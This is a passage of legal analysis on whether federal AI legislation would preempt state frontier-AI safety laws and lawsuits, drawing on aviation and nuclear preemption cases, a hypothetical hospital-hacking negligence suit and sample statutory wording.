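California said it banned new nuclear plants for economic reasons. Storage pools for spent fuel were filling up, and a reactor that ran out of space might have to shut down, which would make nuclear power expensive and unreliable. The utilities pointed out that the legislature had passed the ban as an alternative to a ballot measure that was openly about safety. The Court still accepted the economic explanation, because legislators vote for a law for many reasons and California could have stopped each new plant by refusing it a permit on economic grounds.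 Federal approval meant only that a plant was safe to build, so a utility did not violate any federal order by not building one.

This reasoning seems to let a state save almost any law by giving it an economic purpose. But the Supreme Court also said California could not regulate how companies built or ran a nuclear plant, even for reasons other than safety. In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), six Justices upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining because the Atomic Energy Act does not regulate mining on private land. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three of them, said field preemption had generally depended on what a state did rather than why. The other three thought his discussion of motive went further than the case required.

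So if a federal agency controlled the release of AI models, a state's own limits on releases might not be protected from preemption just because the state called them economic policy. The state would be safer regulating something outside the agency's control, as Virginia did with its mining ban. A close equivalent would be a state law about the electricity that data centers use.

### Damages for plutonium contamination

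Karen Silkwood analyzed plutonium samples at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made reactor fuel. Over three days in November 1974, monitors repeatedly found plutonium on her body, and then in her apartment, where it ruined many of her belongings. She died in an unrelated car accident the following week. Her father sued under Oklahoma law, and the jury awarded $505,000 for her injuries and property and $10 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for reckless or malicious conduct.

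Federal investigators had found only one violation in the incident, a missing record of the dates of two urine samples. But an NRC official testified that he did not think the company was keeping radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", as federal rules required.

In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal law did not preempt the punitive damages, reversing an appeals court. The appeals court had reasoned that the damages interfered with federal safety regulation as much as a state statute would. Congress had created no federal remedy for people injured by radiation, and the Supreme Court majority found it hard to believe that Congress would take away their state remedies without comment.

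The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was the best evidence that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had not preempted state lawsuits over nuclear accidents. Companies had worried that such lawsuits could bankrupt them, so Congress created a system of private insurance and government indemnity that limited total liability to $560 million per accident. It would have had little reason to do this if the 1954 Act had already preempted the lawsuits. When Congress amended Price-Anderson in 1966, a congressional committee rejected a proposal to replace state claims with a federal one.

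Justice Harry Blackmun objected in dissent that Congress had excluded the states from nuclear safety because they lacked technical expertise, yet the majority was letting a jury punish a company for failing to meet the jury's own safety standard. The majority answered that Congress had knowingly accepted this. The history of the Price-Anderson Act makes that answer convincing, but AI has no equivalent law. A person injured by an AI model could still argue that Congress had provided no federal remedy, but would have less evidence that Congress expected state lawsuits to continue.

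The U.S. Supreme Court also limited the preempted field of nuclear safety in *English v. General Electric* (1990), a suit by a laboratory technician who said the company had punished her for reporting safety violations. The Court let her state-law claim continue because its effect on nuclear companies' safety decisions was not sufficiently "direct and substantial". A state could use the same reasoning to defend a law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies.

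### The aviation features applied to AI

Courts found field preemption in aviation partly because aircraft share one physical system. In *Burbank*, the Court feared that local curfews would disrupt air traffic across the country. It noted that the FAA had sometimes enforced curfews and opposed only those it did not manage, so the agency's concern was control of the whole system. Frontier AI has no equivalent of airspace to coordinate. If Ohio restricts a model running on a server there, that does not endanger or delay a model running in Oregon.

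The best argument for treating AI like aviation is that developers release models nationally. An early version of New York's frontier AI bill would have barred releases in the state that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them across state lines, so the developer may have to satisfy the strictest state before publishing them anywhere. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers and gives customers access could instead refuse customers in one state, much as an airline can stop serving a city. But losing California or New York would be expensive, so many developers would probably follow those states' rules everywhere.

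The influence of one large state is a good reason for Congress to act, but a poor reason for a judge to decide that Congress has *already* displaced that state's law. Congress can replace a state's rule itself. In 2016, less than a month after Vermont began requiring labels on genetically modified food, the president signed a law that replaced the requirement with a weaker federal one. National industries can also adapt to more than one standard. When Congress overrode state limits on vehicle pollution in 1967, it let only California seek a waiver, and Fu and Phillips-Robins say carmakers adapted to the two sets of rules.

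The nuclear cases show that field preemption does not require a shared physical system. When California refused new reactors, existing reactors in other states ran as before. The Court relied instead on the federal government's exclusive power to license the transfer, possession and use of nuclear materials.

Unlike airlines and nuclear plants, AI companies do not need federal permission at each step. The FRONTIER Act would not require approval even to release a model, and people do not need a license to use one. AI regulation would begin to resemble nuclear regulation if Congress required licenses to train a model, possess its weights and release it, but the leading proposals of 2026 would require much less.

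An AI agency would also have few rules at first. The Court decided *Burbank* 15 years after Congress passed the Aviation Act, and *Pacific Gas* 29 years after the Atomic Energy Act. By then each agency had written many regulations. An AI agency could face its first preemption case within months, and a developer would then have little to cite except the breadth of the agency's powers. The argument for preemption would become easier to make as the agency wrote more rules, although in principle later rules should not change what Congress intended when it passed the statute.

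The legislative record could help developers more. In 1958, Congress wanted a single agency in charge of air safety. In 1959, the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that nuclear safety was so complex that states were unlikely to be ready to regulate the more hazardous materials "during the foreseeable future". Members of Congress could easily say something similar about testing AI models for biological or cyber risks, where the federal government has classified information and national security expertise that states lack. They would have a harder time saying this about state laws that mainly require developers to publish safety plans, since the state does not have to judge whether a model is safe under those laws.

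Jung writes that a bill by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would let federal agencies "occupy the entire field of AI regulation". The bill would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent legal basis and direct it to help agencies develop voluntary best practices. That seems unlikely to be enough to occupy the field, because voluntary practices create no federal duties, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had exclusive power to issue licenses.

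AI differs most from aviation and nuclear power in its history of state and federal regulation. The federal government began regulating flight in 1926 and owned nuclear technology until 1954, whereas private companies developed frontier AI without federal licenses. Several states also passed frontier safety laws before Congress did. States have no long tradition of regulating model development, but neither does the federal government. That makes it harder for a developer to persuade a court to set aside the presumption against preemption, as the Supreme Court did in *Locke* because of the long federal history of regulating ships.

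People also use AI in many fields that states already regulate, including medicine, lending and education. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws about AI, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states banned using AI to create child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual sexual images, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it. These laws have little to do with whether a model is safe to release.

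The U.S. Supreme Court opened its opinion in *Burbank* by quoting at length from an 1852 case about harbor pilots. According to the passage, some subjects of commerce demand "a single uniform rule", while others need different rules for different local conditions. Air traffic belongs almost entirely to the first group. The distinction between developing AI models and using them is similar.

### Aircraft design, flight or airline service

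In aviation cases, courts often apply different law to an aircraft's design, its flight and an airline's care of passengers on the ground. A court would have to decide which of these a federally certified AI model most resembles.

A frontier AI model resembles an aircraft design when its developer finishes training it, submits it for testing and distributes identical copies. Every copy then has the same flaws, as every aircraft built to a defective design does. If courts applied this comparison, state standards of care would usually survive preemption, as they did in *Sikkelee*, unless federal approval prevented the developer from making the change that a jury thought it should have made.

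AI developers change their products far more often than aircraft manufacturers do. A manufacturer needs the FAA's approval for a major design change, while an AI developer can adjust a model's instructions or add a filter within days. If a federal AI agency left such changes to developers, they would find it hard to argue that federal law stopped them from fixing a problem. Requiring new approval for each significant update would strengthen that defense, but it could delay urgent safety fixes. If the agency approved only the original version, the model that caused an injury might not be the one the agency had tested.

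A hosted model is more like an aircraft in flight, because the developer controls the servers, can look for misuse and can shut the model down immediately. Lycoming had no such control over an engine it had built 36 years before the Sikkelee crash. Critics of one-time certification also want regulators to pay more attention to operation. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) argues that regulators certifying a model cannot predict every task it will perform or every tool it will use, because some of those tools will not exist yet. He would use testing before release as a baseline and continuously assess how AI systems behave afterward. Stoica is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and also chairs Arena, a company that ranks AI models, so he has a commercial interest in frequent evaluation.

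Stoica's comparison with people is only partly convincing. Governments do not imprison people for being capable of crime, but they require a license to possess plutonium, whatever the owner plans to do with it. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is in some ways closer to plutonium than to a person, especially if anyone can copy its weights. His focus on conduct makes more sense for a model whose main danger is giving customers bad advice.

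The comparison with flight also has a legal weakness. An AI agency that only tested models before release would have no equivalent of the FAA's flight rules, which supplied the federal standard in *Abdullah*. It may be unclear who operates a model. A bank might build a product on it and decide what it can do, and the bank's customers might give it instructions. If the developer has published the weights, it may have no role in operating the model.

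The comparison to an airline's continuing service favors states most, because in *Elassaad* the Third Circuit left the care of passengers after arrival to state law. AI companies also bill customers, advertise, store personal data and answer complaints, and states could regulate those activities without deciding whether a model is safe. However, a subscription to an AI model has no event like a plane's landing that tells a court the dangerous part is over, and the customer may receive harmful instructions through the service itself.

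One incident could fit all three comparisons. Suppose a criminal uses a hosted model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital could accuse the developer of training the model carelessly (design), failing to notice suspicious activity (operation) or selling access without checking the buyer's identity (service). All three claims involve the same company, whereas aviation usually separates the roles, with Boeing building aircraft and airlines flying them.

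A court would probably do better to classify each claim than the model as a whole. It could ask which of the developer's decisions caused the harm and whether a federal rule governed that decision, which is close to the Ninth Circuit's approach in aviation. Classifying by claim would encourage lawyers to describe a design problem as a service problem, or the reverse, depending on which standard helped their client. But courts already have to look past such labels, and classifying the whole model would preempt too much or too little.

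### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA delegates most of its certification work, often to the manufacturer's own engineers. The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this delegation can fail. Two of the new airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to false sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. An international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA had not known enough about the software to assess it independently. House committee investigators later found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA and that the agency's oversight was inadequate.

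Cahill (2023), in *When Federal Standards Crash and Burn*, says whistleblowers revealed severe lapses in certification and a culture that encouraged unsafe design and manufacturing. She wants courts to follow *Sikkelee* and let people sue over aircraft design under state law. She also says most US jurisdictions preempt all state claims in aviation safety cases, which overstates the problem because the leading federal appeals decisions mostly leave design to state law. But her main argument does not depend on that claim. If federal reviewers can miss a dangerous feature, a certificate is weak evidence that the manufacturer was careful.

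The 2026 AI proposals would make testers more independent than the Boeing employees who review Boeing's work for the FAA. However, under the FRONTIER Act each developer would hire its own verifier. Few companies would be large enough to need one, so a verifier that lost a client might lose much of its income. Verifiers would therefore have a financial reason to avoid harsh conclusions, even though none of their staff worked for the developer.

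FAA engineers and their delegates can compare an aircraft with established design standards, but private AI evaluators have no settled method for measuring loss of control over AI systems. Both depend on the company for information. Anthropic's plan would reduce that dependence by giving evaluators access, but they could still miss a danger that the developer had hidden or failed to notice.

Even if AI verifiers were more independent than the FAA's delegates, AI developers would have a weaker argument for preemption than aircraft manufacturers do, because a private verifier's report, unlike a type certificate, is not a federal decision.

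### Federal review and the case for state lawsuits

Poor federal review makes state lawsuits more valuable. Lawyers can obtain company documents that the regulator never saw, and the threat of damages gives a developer a reason to look for problems that the required tests do not cover. These benefits matter most in an AI agency's early years, when it would know least about which tests predict real harm.

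Better review would weaken this argument but not defeat it. In *Silkwood*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Congress considered the federal commission more qualified than the states to set nuclear safety standards. It still allowed the punitive damages, without finding that federal inspectors had done a bad job. Even an expert regulator will not prevent every accident, and it usually cannot pay the people who are hurt.

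Lawsuits can also make federal review worse. If plaintiffs can use an evaluator's report against a developer, the developer may disclose less or run fewer optional tests. Congress could limit the use of some reports in court without ending the right to sue. It would have to draft the limit carefully, or companies could hide ordinary evidence of negligence by giving it to an evaluator.

The quality of review matters less when a judge decides preemption. A scandal like the 737 MAX cannot change what Congress intended in 1958, and in *Sikkelee* the Third Circuit refused to ignore type certificates merely because the FAA delegates so much of the work. A person suing an AI developer would usually do better to show that federal reviewers never decided the disputed safety question than that they reviewed the model badly. For example, if reviewers never considered whether a model should refuse a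 certain kind of request, a jury could consider it without contradicting a federal decision.

### The closest precedent for each part of AI oversight

No single precedent fits all of an AI agency's work, so the table gives the closest one for each part and the main way it differs.

| Part of AI oversight | Closest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | Aircraft type certificate | AI models change more often, and some proposals involve no federal approval |
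| Controlling the most dangerous capabilities | Nuclear safety | The federal government never had a monopoly on AI, and the leading proposals do not license possession |
| Running a hosted model | Aircraft in flight | No federal controller directs the model, and no general federal rule forbids careless operation |
| Dealing with customers | Airline service after landing | The danger has no clear end point |
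| Using AI in medicine, lending or education | State control over the economics of nuclear power | State rules on these uses often concern safety as well as cost |
| Compensating people for harm | State damages for radiation injuries | No law like the Price-Anderson Act shows that Congress expected state lawsuits |

Nuclear power is the better guide to dividing authority, because most of the AI proposals would put catastrophic risks under federal control and leave many other subjects to the states. Aviation is the better guide to testing, because approving a product that a company will copy many times is more like issuing a type certificate than licensing a reactor. A developer could cite *Pacific Gas* to argue for a broad federal field of AI safety. But it would also have to address *Silkwood*, in which the Court recognized a federal field of nuclear safety and still upheld the state's power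 to award $10 million in punitive damages.

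## What the aviation cases predict for state AI laws and lawsuits

Suppose Congress created an FAA-style AI agency and was as unclear about state law as it was in 1958. Call the statute the hypothetical Act. It would work like this:

- Developers must submit every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power to the agency for testing.
- The agency certifies models that pass. It can block the release of a model that fails, or order a certified one off the market.
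- The agency issues "minimum standards" for the safety of these models.
- A savings clause preserves "any other remedies provided by law".
- No clause mentions preemption.

This proposal would give the federal government more power than the FRONTIER Act, which would not require approval before release, and it is much vaguer about state law. No court has ruled on a statute like this, so the results below are all predictions, and some are little better than guesses.

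### The state laws at risk

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also lets the office accept compliance with a federal reporting requirement in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict.

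New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers revised it after passage to follow California's law more closely, but kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The act also creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither California nor New York requires developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

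Illinois passed its frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the federal discussion draft of June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes SB 315 and the California and New York laws as "closely related" to the FRONTIER Act's provisions on transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

### Five state measures under the hypothetical Act

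The table applies five judicial approaches to five measures that states have adopted or might adopt. Disclosure and incident reporting represent laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

| State measure | *Burbank*'s reasoning | *Abdullah* | *Sikkelee* | Second Circuit | *Cleveland* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state's own approval before release | Preempted: fifty separate approvals would disrupt a national decision | Preempted: a second safety license falls inside the field | Probably preempted if the state refuses a certified model | Preempted: the purpose and effect are to control releases | Uncertain: "minimum standards" helps the state, but the savings clause protects remedies, not licenses |
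| Disclosure and incident reporting | Probably stands: reports disrupt no federal operation | Probably preempted: even consistent rules fall in an occupied field | Stands: a developer can obey both governments | Uncertain: the purpose is safety, but the effect on releases is small | Probably stands: it adds to a minimum |
| Annual independent audits | Uncertain: it depends on what auditors can demand | Probably preempted, for the same reason | Stands, unless an auditor demands a change that needs federal approval | Probably preempted if auditors judge whether a model is safe | Probably stands: it adds to a minimum |
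| Negligence suit over a certified model | Proceeds, probably under state law: *Burbank* was not about compensation | Proceeds under a federal standard of care | Proceeds under a state standard, unless a conflict blocks it | Proceeds, but probably under a federal standard | Proceeds under a state standard |
| Conditions on models the state buys | Stands: the state resembles an airport's proprietor | Stands: the state is choosing a product for itself | Stands: no federal rule makes the state buy a certified model | Stands, if the conditions cover only the state's own purchases | Stands: Congress showed no clear purpose to control state purchasing |

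A state requirement that models be approved before release is the measure most likely to be preempted. The federal agency would already have decided whether to allow the same model, so a state that decided the opposite would be overruling it. The state could cite *Huron*, which upheld Detroit's smoke rules for ships. But Detroit was regulating air pollution, which federal boiler inspectors had not considered, while a state approval board would probably assess the same cyberattack and biological weapons risks as the federal agency.

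For disclosure rules, the result depends on how a judge describes the preempted field. California's SB 53 falls within "the safety of frontier models", since a developer's framework is a safety document. It falls mostly outside "the decision to release a frontier model", because a developer can publish its framework and report an incident without delaying a release. This narrower description fits the hypothetical Act better, because testing and blocking are the only powers over releases that Congress would have created. A court following *Abdullah* might still choose the broader one.

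It is harder to predict whether state audit requirements would survive preemption, because "audit" can mean very different work. Checking whether a company did what it promised in its framework is close to financial auditing, and a state could defend requiring it as protection against deception. Requiring an auditor to certify that a model is safe enough for the public would repeat the federal test. A state that wanted its law to survive would require only the first kind of audit and give the auditor no power to delay a release.

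States have their strongest defense against preemption when they act as buyers. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), the Supreme Court let a Massachusetts agency require a labor agreement on a cleanup project it owned, although a state could not have imposed that agreement as a regulator. But in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Court struck down Wisconsin's policy of refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law, because the state was punishing the companies' conduct rather than trying to get supplies. So a state could probably require a chatbot for its benefits office to pass the state's own tests, but it probably could not refuse to deal with any developer that sold untested models to anyone else.

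### A hospital sues over a certified model

An invented example shows what the different standards would mean in court. A developer ran a model on its own servers. The agency tested the model's ability to help with cyberattacks, found it within the permitted limit and certified the model. A criminal then used the model through an ordinary paid account to find flaws in a hospital's network and write the code to exploit them. The hospital's systems were down for nine days, a patient died after an ambulance had to go elsewhere, and the losses came to $40 million.

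The developer had built a monitor that flags accounts making repeated attempts to break into a network, but left it switched off because it slowed the service. Running the monitor would have cost $200,000 a year. The agency had no rule about account monitors and never considered them.

Under ordinary state negligence law, the hospital would argue that a reasonable developer would have turned the monitor on. Judge Learned Hand put a well-known version of this test into algebra in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose there was a 2 percent chance each year that an attack of this kind would succeed because the monitor was off:

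*B* = $200,000

*P* × *L* = 0.02 × $40,000,000 = $800,000

On those figures the developer was careless. The two sides of the calculation would be equal if the probability of such an attack were 0.5 percent, so experts would spend much of the trial arguing about how likely such attacks were. Juries do not have to use the formula, but it shows why a cheap safeguard matters so much to the hospital.

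The next table shows how the five approaches would change the case. For *Abdullah*, it assumes that the agency has a general rule against careless operation.

| Approach | What the hospital must prove about the monitor | Effect of the federal certificate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Burbank*'s reasoning | Probably that a reasonable developer would have used it | Some evidence of care | A jury decides |
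| *Abdullah* | Running the service without it was careless under the federal rule | Some evidence of care, but not conclusive | A jury decides |
| *Sikkelee* | A reasonable developer would have used it | Blocks the claim only if federal law stopped the developer from turning the monitor on | A jury decides |
| Second Circuit | Probably that the developer broke a federal rule, general or specific | Strong evidence, especially if the agency had reviewed monitoring | Uncertain |
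| *Cleveland* | A reasonable developer would have used it | Shows that the model met a minimum | A jury decides |

The outcome in the *Sikkelee* row depends on what the agency certified. If the certificate covers only the trained model, the developer could have switched the monitor on that afternoon, and its preemption defense fails. If the certificate covers the whole service, including filters and monitoring, the developer would argue that it could not make the change without the agency's approval. In the 2018 appeal over the Cessna engine, the Third Circuit required clear evidence that the FAA would have refused the change. An AI agency would be unlikely to refuse a safeguard against hacking, so this defense looks weak on these facts.

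A developer could also argue that *Abdullah* applies instead of *Sikkelee*, because *Abdullah* governs operation and the complaint is about how the company ran its service. That would be a fair reading of the two cases, but it would help the developer only if the federal standard were easier to meet than the state's.

Even if a court rejected preemption completely, a plaintiff such as the hospital could still lose on state-law grounds. The hospital must show that the monitor would have stopped the attack, and the developer would reply that the criminal could have switched to another model, perhaps one with published weights. Many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could reduce the hospital's recovery even if the patient's family won in full. Some judges would also hesitate to make a company pay for a stranger's crime.

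### If the agency has no general rule

The hypothetical Act would not require the agency to write an equivalent of 14 C.F.R. 91.13(a), the FAA's ban on careless or reckless flying. Without such a rule, a court that wanted to follow *Abdullah* would find that federal law occupies the field, but the hospital would have no federal standard to use.

A court could require the hospital to prove the breach of a specific rule. No rule mentioned account monitors, so the hospital would lose before trial. A court could also treat the certificate as the standard of care, as Judge Brann did with the Cessna engine, and the hospital would still lose. Either way, the savings clause would preserve claims that almost no plaintiff could win.

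The court could instead read the missing rule as a sign that Congress did not mean to replace state negligence law. The Third Circuit took that view of aircraft design in *Sikkelee* and would probably do the same for AI, but judges in New York might not. In *Fabia*, the court extended the federal field to design but allowed the negligence claim under 91.13(a), and it is unclear what it would have done without that rule.

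This gives the agency an odd amount of influence over private lawsuits. A one-sentence rule against careless deployment could let the hospital's case proceed in a court that had already held that federal law occupies the field. If the court had not held that, the developer could cite the rule as a new argument that it should. To avoid both effects, the agency could state in the rule that it does not displace state standards of care, and courts would probably give that statement some weight.

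### When would the field close?

A developer would want field preemption to begin on the day the President signed the hypothetical Act. Later rules cannot change what Congress intended when it passed the statute, and the majority in *Burbank* relied more on the agencies' powers than on their rules.

States have a better precedent for arguing that preemption starts later, once federal regulators act. In *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down Washington State's design rules for oil tankers because Congress had taken over that subject. But tugboat escorts came under a different part of the federal law, and the Court let the state's escort requirement stand for the time being because the federal government had neither issued its own rule nor decided that none was needed.

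*Freightliner v. Myrick*, the 1995 case on express clauses, is even more useful to states. Injured drivers claimed that trucks should have had antilock brakes. A federal agency had once regulated truck brakes, but a court had suspended the rule. The Supreme Court let the claims continue because there was no federal standard for them to contradict, and the agency's power to set one did not by itself displace state law.

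A third possibility is that federal law never preempts an entire field. Courts following *Cleveland* or *Sikkelee* would compare each state duty with what the agency had actually decided, no matter how many rules it wrote.

These positions would give different results during the agency's first years. Suppose Congress passes the hypothetical Act in March 2027, and a developer has an incident that June that SB 53 requires it to report. The agency issues its first standards in March 2028 and certifies the model in the hospital case in September 2028. If the Act preempts the field on enactment, the developer doesn't have to report the incident to California, and no federal rule yet requires it to tell anyone else. If preemption begins when the agency issues rules, California's law applies until at least March 2028. Under *Sikkelee*, the state law continues to apply, and the certificate gives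 the developer a possible defense only from September 2028.

The middle answer, in which federal rules displace state ones subject by subject, seems the most sensible for this statute. Congress would have asked for "minimum standards", and no minimum exists until the agency writes those standards. The Ninth Circuit also takes a similar approach in aviation. But *Burbank* is a Supreme Court decision and *Ray* dealt with a different statute, so a trial judge could reasonably reject this answer.

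### What the Supreme Court did in 2026

Two 2026 decisions give the best evidence of how the current Justices would treat a statute that is silent on preemption, though neither was about aviation or AI.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber, who worked for a subcontractor of the military contractor Fluor, killed five people and wounded 17. The Army found that Fluor had supervised him so poorly that he could borrow tools to build the bomb and walk around the base unescorted for nearly an hour. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted the bomber, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. He sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law.

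A federal appeals court held that federal law preempted any such suit arising from combat. The Supreme Court vacated that decision by six votes to three and sent the case back. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that no statute or constitutional provision preempted the claim, and repeated an earlier statement that there is no preemption "in vacuo", meaning without some federal text to support it. The federal government's interest in running a war is about as strong as a federal interest can be. If that interest did not displace state negligence law where the contractor had allegedly disobeyed its instructions, a general federal interest in AI safety is unlikely to do so.

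Thomas also used an example that closely fits the hospital case. The government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it. A state can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because the manufacturer can meet both requirements. An agency that limited a model's hacking ability but had no policy on account monitors would have left the developer in much the same position.

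*Hencely* is a limited guide because it concerned a contractor's defense and involved no regulatory statute from which to infer field preemption. The majority did not question *Burbank*, *Locke* or *Arizona*. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, argued in dissent that some subjects are so completely federal that state law has no place in them and the presumption against preemption does not apply. A developer could use that argument against applying state law to models that can help build weapons.

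Two months later, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a manufacturer in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed a form of lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label had no cancer warning. The EPA had approved that label after repeatedly concluding that the active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer, and the company had to use the label as approved. The Court held 7–2 that federal law preempted Durnell's claim. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) noted that the Justices did not divide along the usual ideological lines.

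The Court treated an agency's approval of one product as a binding federal requirement, as a certified AI developer would want courts to do under the hypothetical Act. But Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on an express clause in the pesticide statute that bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The hypothetical Act has no such clause, and the opinion declined to decide whether the claim was also impliedly preempted. In *Mortier* (1991), the Court had refused to find that the same pesticide statute occupied the whole field of pesticide regulation.

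Other parts of *Durnell* favor states or injured people. Kavanaugh distinguished safety warnings, which the EPA reviews, from claims about how well a pesticide works, which it does not. People can still challenge those effectiveness claims under state law. He also pointed out that a state may ban a registered pesticide because Congress expressly left states power over sale and use. A similar provision would help a state AI approval board, but the hypothetical Act does not contain one.

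The votes suggest that preemption depends heavily on the text. Commenting on *Hencely* before the Court decided *Durnell*, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, described Roberts, Alito and Kavanaugh as favoring broader preemption and placed Thomas and Justice Neil Gorsuch on the other side. Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan and Barrett voted against preemption in *Hencely*, where no text supported it, and then for it in *Durnell*, where a clause did. Two cases are a small sample, though, and the facts differed in many other ways.

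In a separate opinion in *Durnell*, Thomas went further than his colleagues and questioned whether an agency's action can be supreme "Law" under the Constitution, since Congress and the President did not enact it. He accepted that companies should probably not have to obey contradictory commands. If his doubts gained support, an AI agency would have trouble using its rules to bar states from regulating a field that Congress had left open to them.

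Today's Supreme Court would most likely not infer from the hypothetical Act that Congress had preempted the field of AI safety. It would probably still protect a developer whose certificate left it no lawful way to do what a state demanded. The Court quoted its 2025 decision in *Martin v. United States* for that basic rule. The overall result would be close to *Sikkelee*. But a case could take years to reach the Justices, and until then judges in each circuit would follow that circuit's precedents.

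### Wording that would settle the disputes

Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty by adding a few sentences to the statute. The table gives sample wording for each disputed question, first for a Congress that wants to leave room for state law and then for one that wants federal control.

| Question | To leave states room | To put the federal government in control |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | This Act preempts state laws requiring approval before release. It preempts no other state law, expressly or by implication, unless a person could not comply with both. | This Act preempts every state law on the safety of covered models, including common-law duties. |
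| Floor or ceiling | A state may enforce any requirement more protective than the corresponding federal one. Courts shall compare requirements one at a time. | No state may impose a requirement different from, or in addition to, a federal requirement. |
| Timing | Preemption on a subject begins when a final federal rule on it takes effect, and ends if the rule lapses. | Preemption begins on enactment. |
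| Standard and remedy | State law governs the standard of care, causation and damages. | Federal standards govern the standard of care. State law governs causation and damages. |
| Certification | Certification is not a defense to a state-law claim and does not preempt one. A jury may consider it as evidence. | A developer is not liable under state law for a feature that the agency reviewed and approved. |

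The timing clause in the middle column has a precedent in railroad safety law, which lets states regulate a subject until the federal government issues a rule covering it. The clause would prevent a gap in which a developer reports incidents to nobody.

Small differences in a statute's wording can change the result of a lawsuit. In *Durnell* and several earlier cases, the Court treated the duties behind state injury claims as state "requirements". If Congress wants to block state legislation but not injury suits, it therefore has to say so or use another word. In *Sprietsma*, the boat propeller case, the Court held that the phrase "law or regulation" did not cover injury suits.

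A clause saying that certification is no defense can also fail to preserve state claims. The pesticide statute provides that registration is no defense to "any offense under this subchapter". Durnell argued that this clause barred Monsanto from using its registration against him, but the majority read it as covering only federal enforcement. Car safety law has a stronger clause, under which meeting a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability, but the Supreme Court still found conflict preemption in *Geier*. The sample clause therefore states both that certification is not a defense and that it does not preempt the claim.

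Some of these choices are policy questions that better drafting cannot settle. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June discussion draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted state law so broadly. Clearer wording alone would not resolve that objection, because a precise clause can preempt as much state law as a vague one.

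### The limit from Murphy v. NCAA

The Constitution also limits how Congress can preempt state law. New Jersey wanted to legalize sports betting, but a federal statute barred states from authorizing it. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down the statute because Congress can regulate people and businesses directly but cannot give orders to state legislatures.

The Court then explained that a clause is valid preemption only if it exercises one of Congress's constitutional powers and is best read as regulating private parties. One of its examples was the 1978 airline clause, which is worded as a command to states but gives airlines a federal right to set prices, routes and services without state interference. The ban on authorizing sports betting did not meet the second requirement, because it gave private parties no right and imposed no duty on them.

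An AI statute can easily meet this test if it gives developers a right to release certified models free of particular state duties. Congress could not order states to adopt the federal test, make state officials carry it out, or forbid a legislature to repeal its own AI law. A clause dictating which models state agencies may buy for their own use would be harder to defend, because it would regulate the state's own conduct.

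### The FRONTIER Act against the list

The FRONTIER Act should pass the *Murphy* test. Section 9(b) is worded as a ban on state laws, but it frees developers from state obligations just as the 1978 clause frees airlines. The bill also lets state attorneys general join its enforcement system but does not require them to.

Section 9 names three preempted subjects, which is far better than silence on scope, but it does not expressly rule out implied preemption. States could argue that by listing some subjects, Congress implied that it preempted nothing else, a principle Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Gorsuch, quoted with approval in her *Durnell* dissent. Developers might cite supporters' statements about uniformity. Representative Scott Peters, for example, praised the bill for setting uniform standards instead of a state-by-state patchwork, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.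 The majority in *Burbank* relied on a similar remark by Representative Staggers, but such remarks would probably persuade fewer Justices today.

The July text sets a ceiling on the three subjects, and Trahan's November summary would turn it into a floor. The July text would take effect at once, but it gives the Under Secretary up to 180 days to set up the system through which developers report critical incidents. For up to six months, a developer might have no federal office to report to and no enforceable duty to tell a state.

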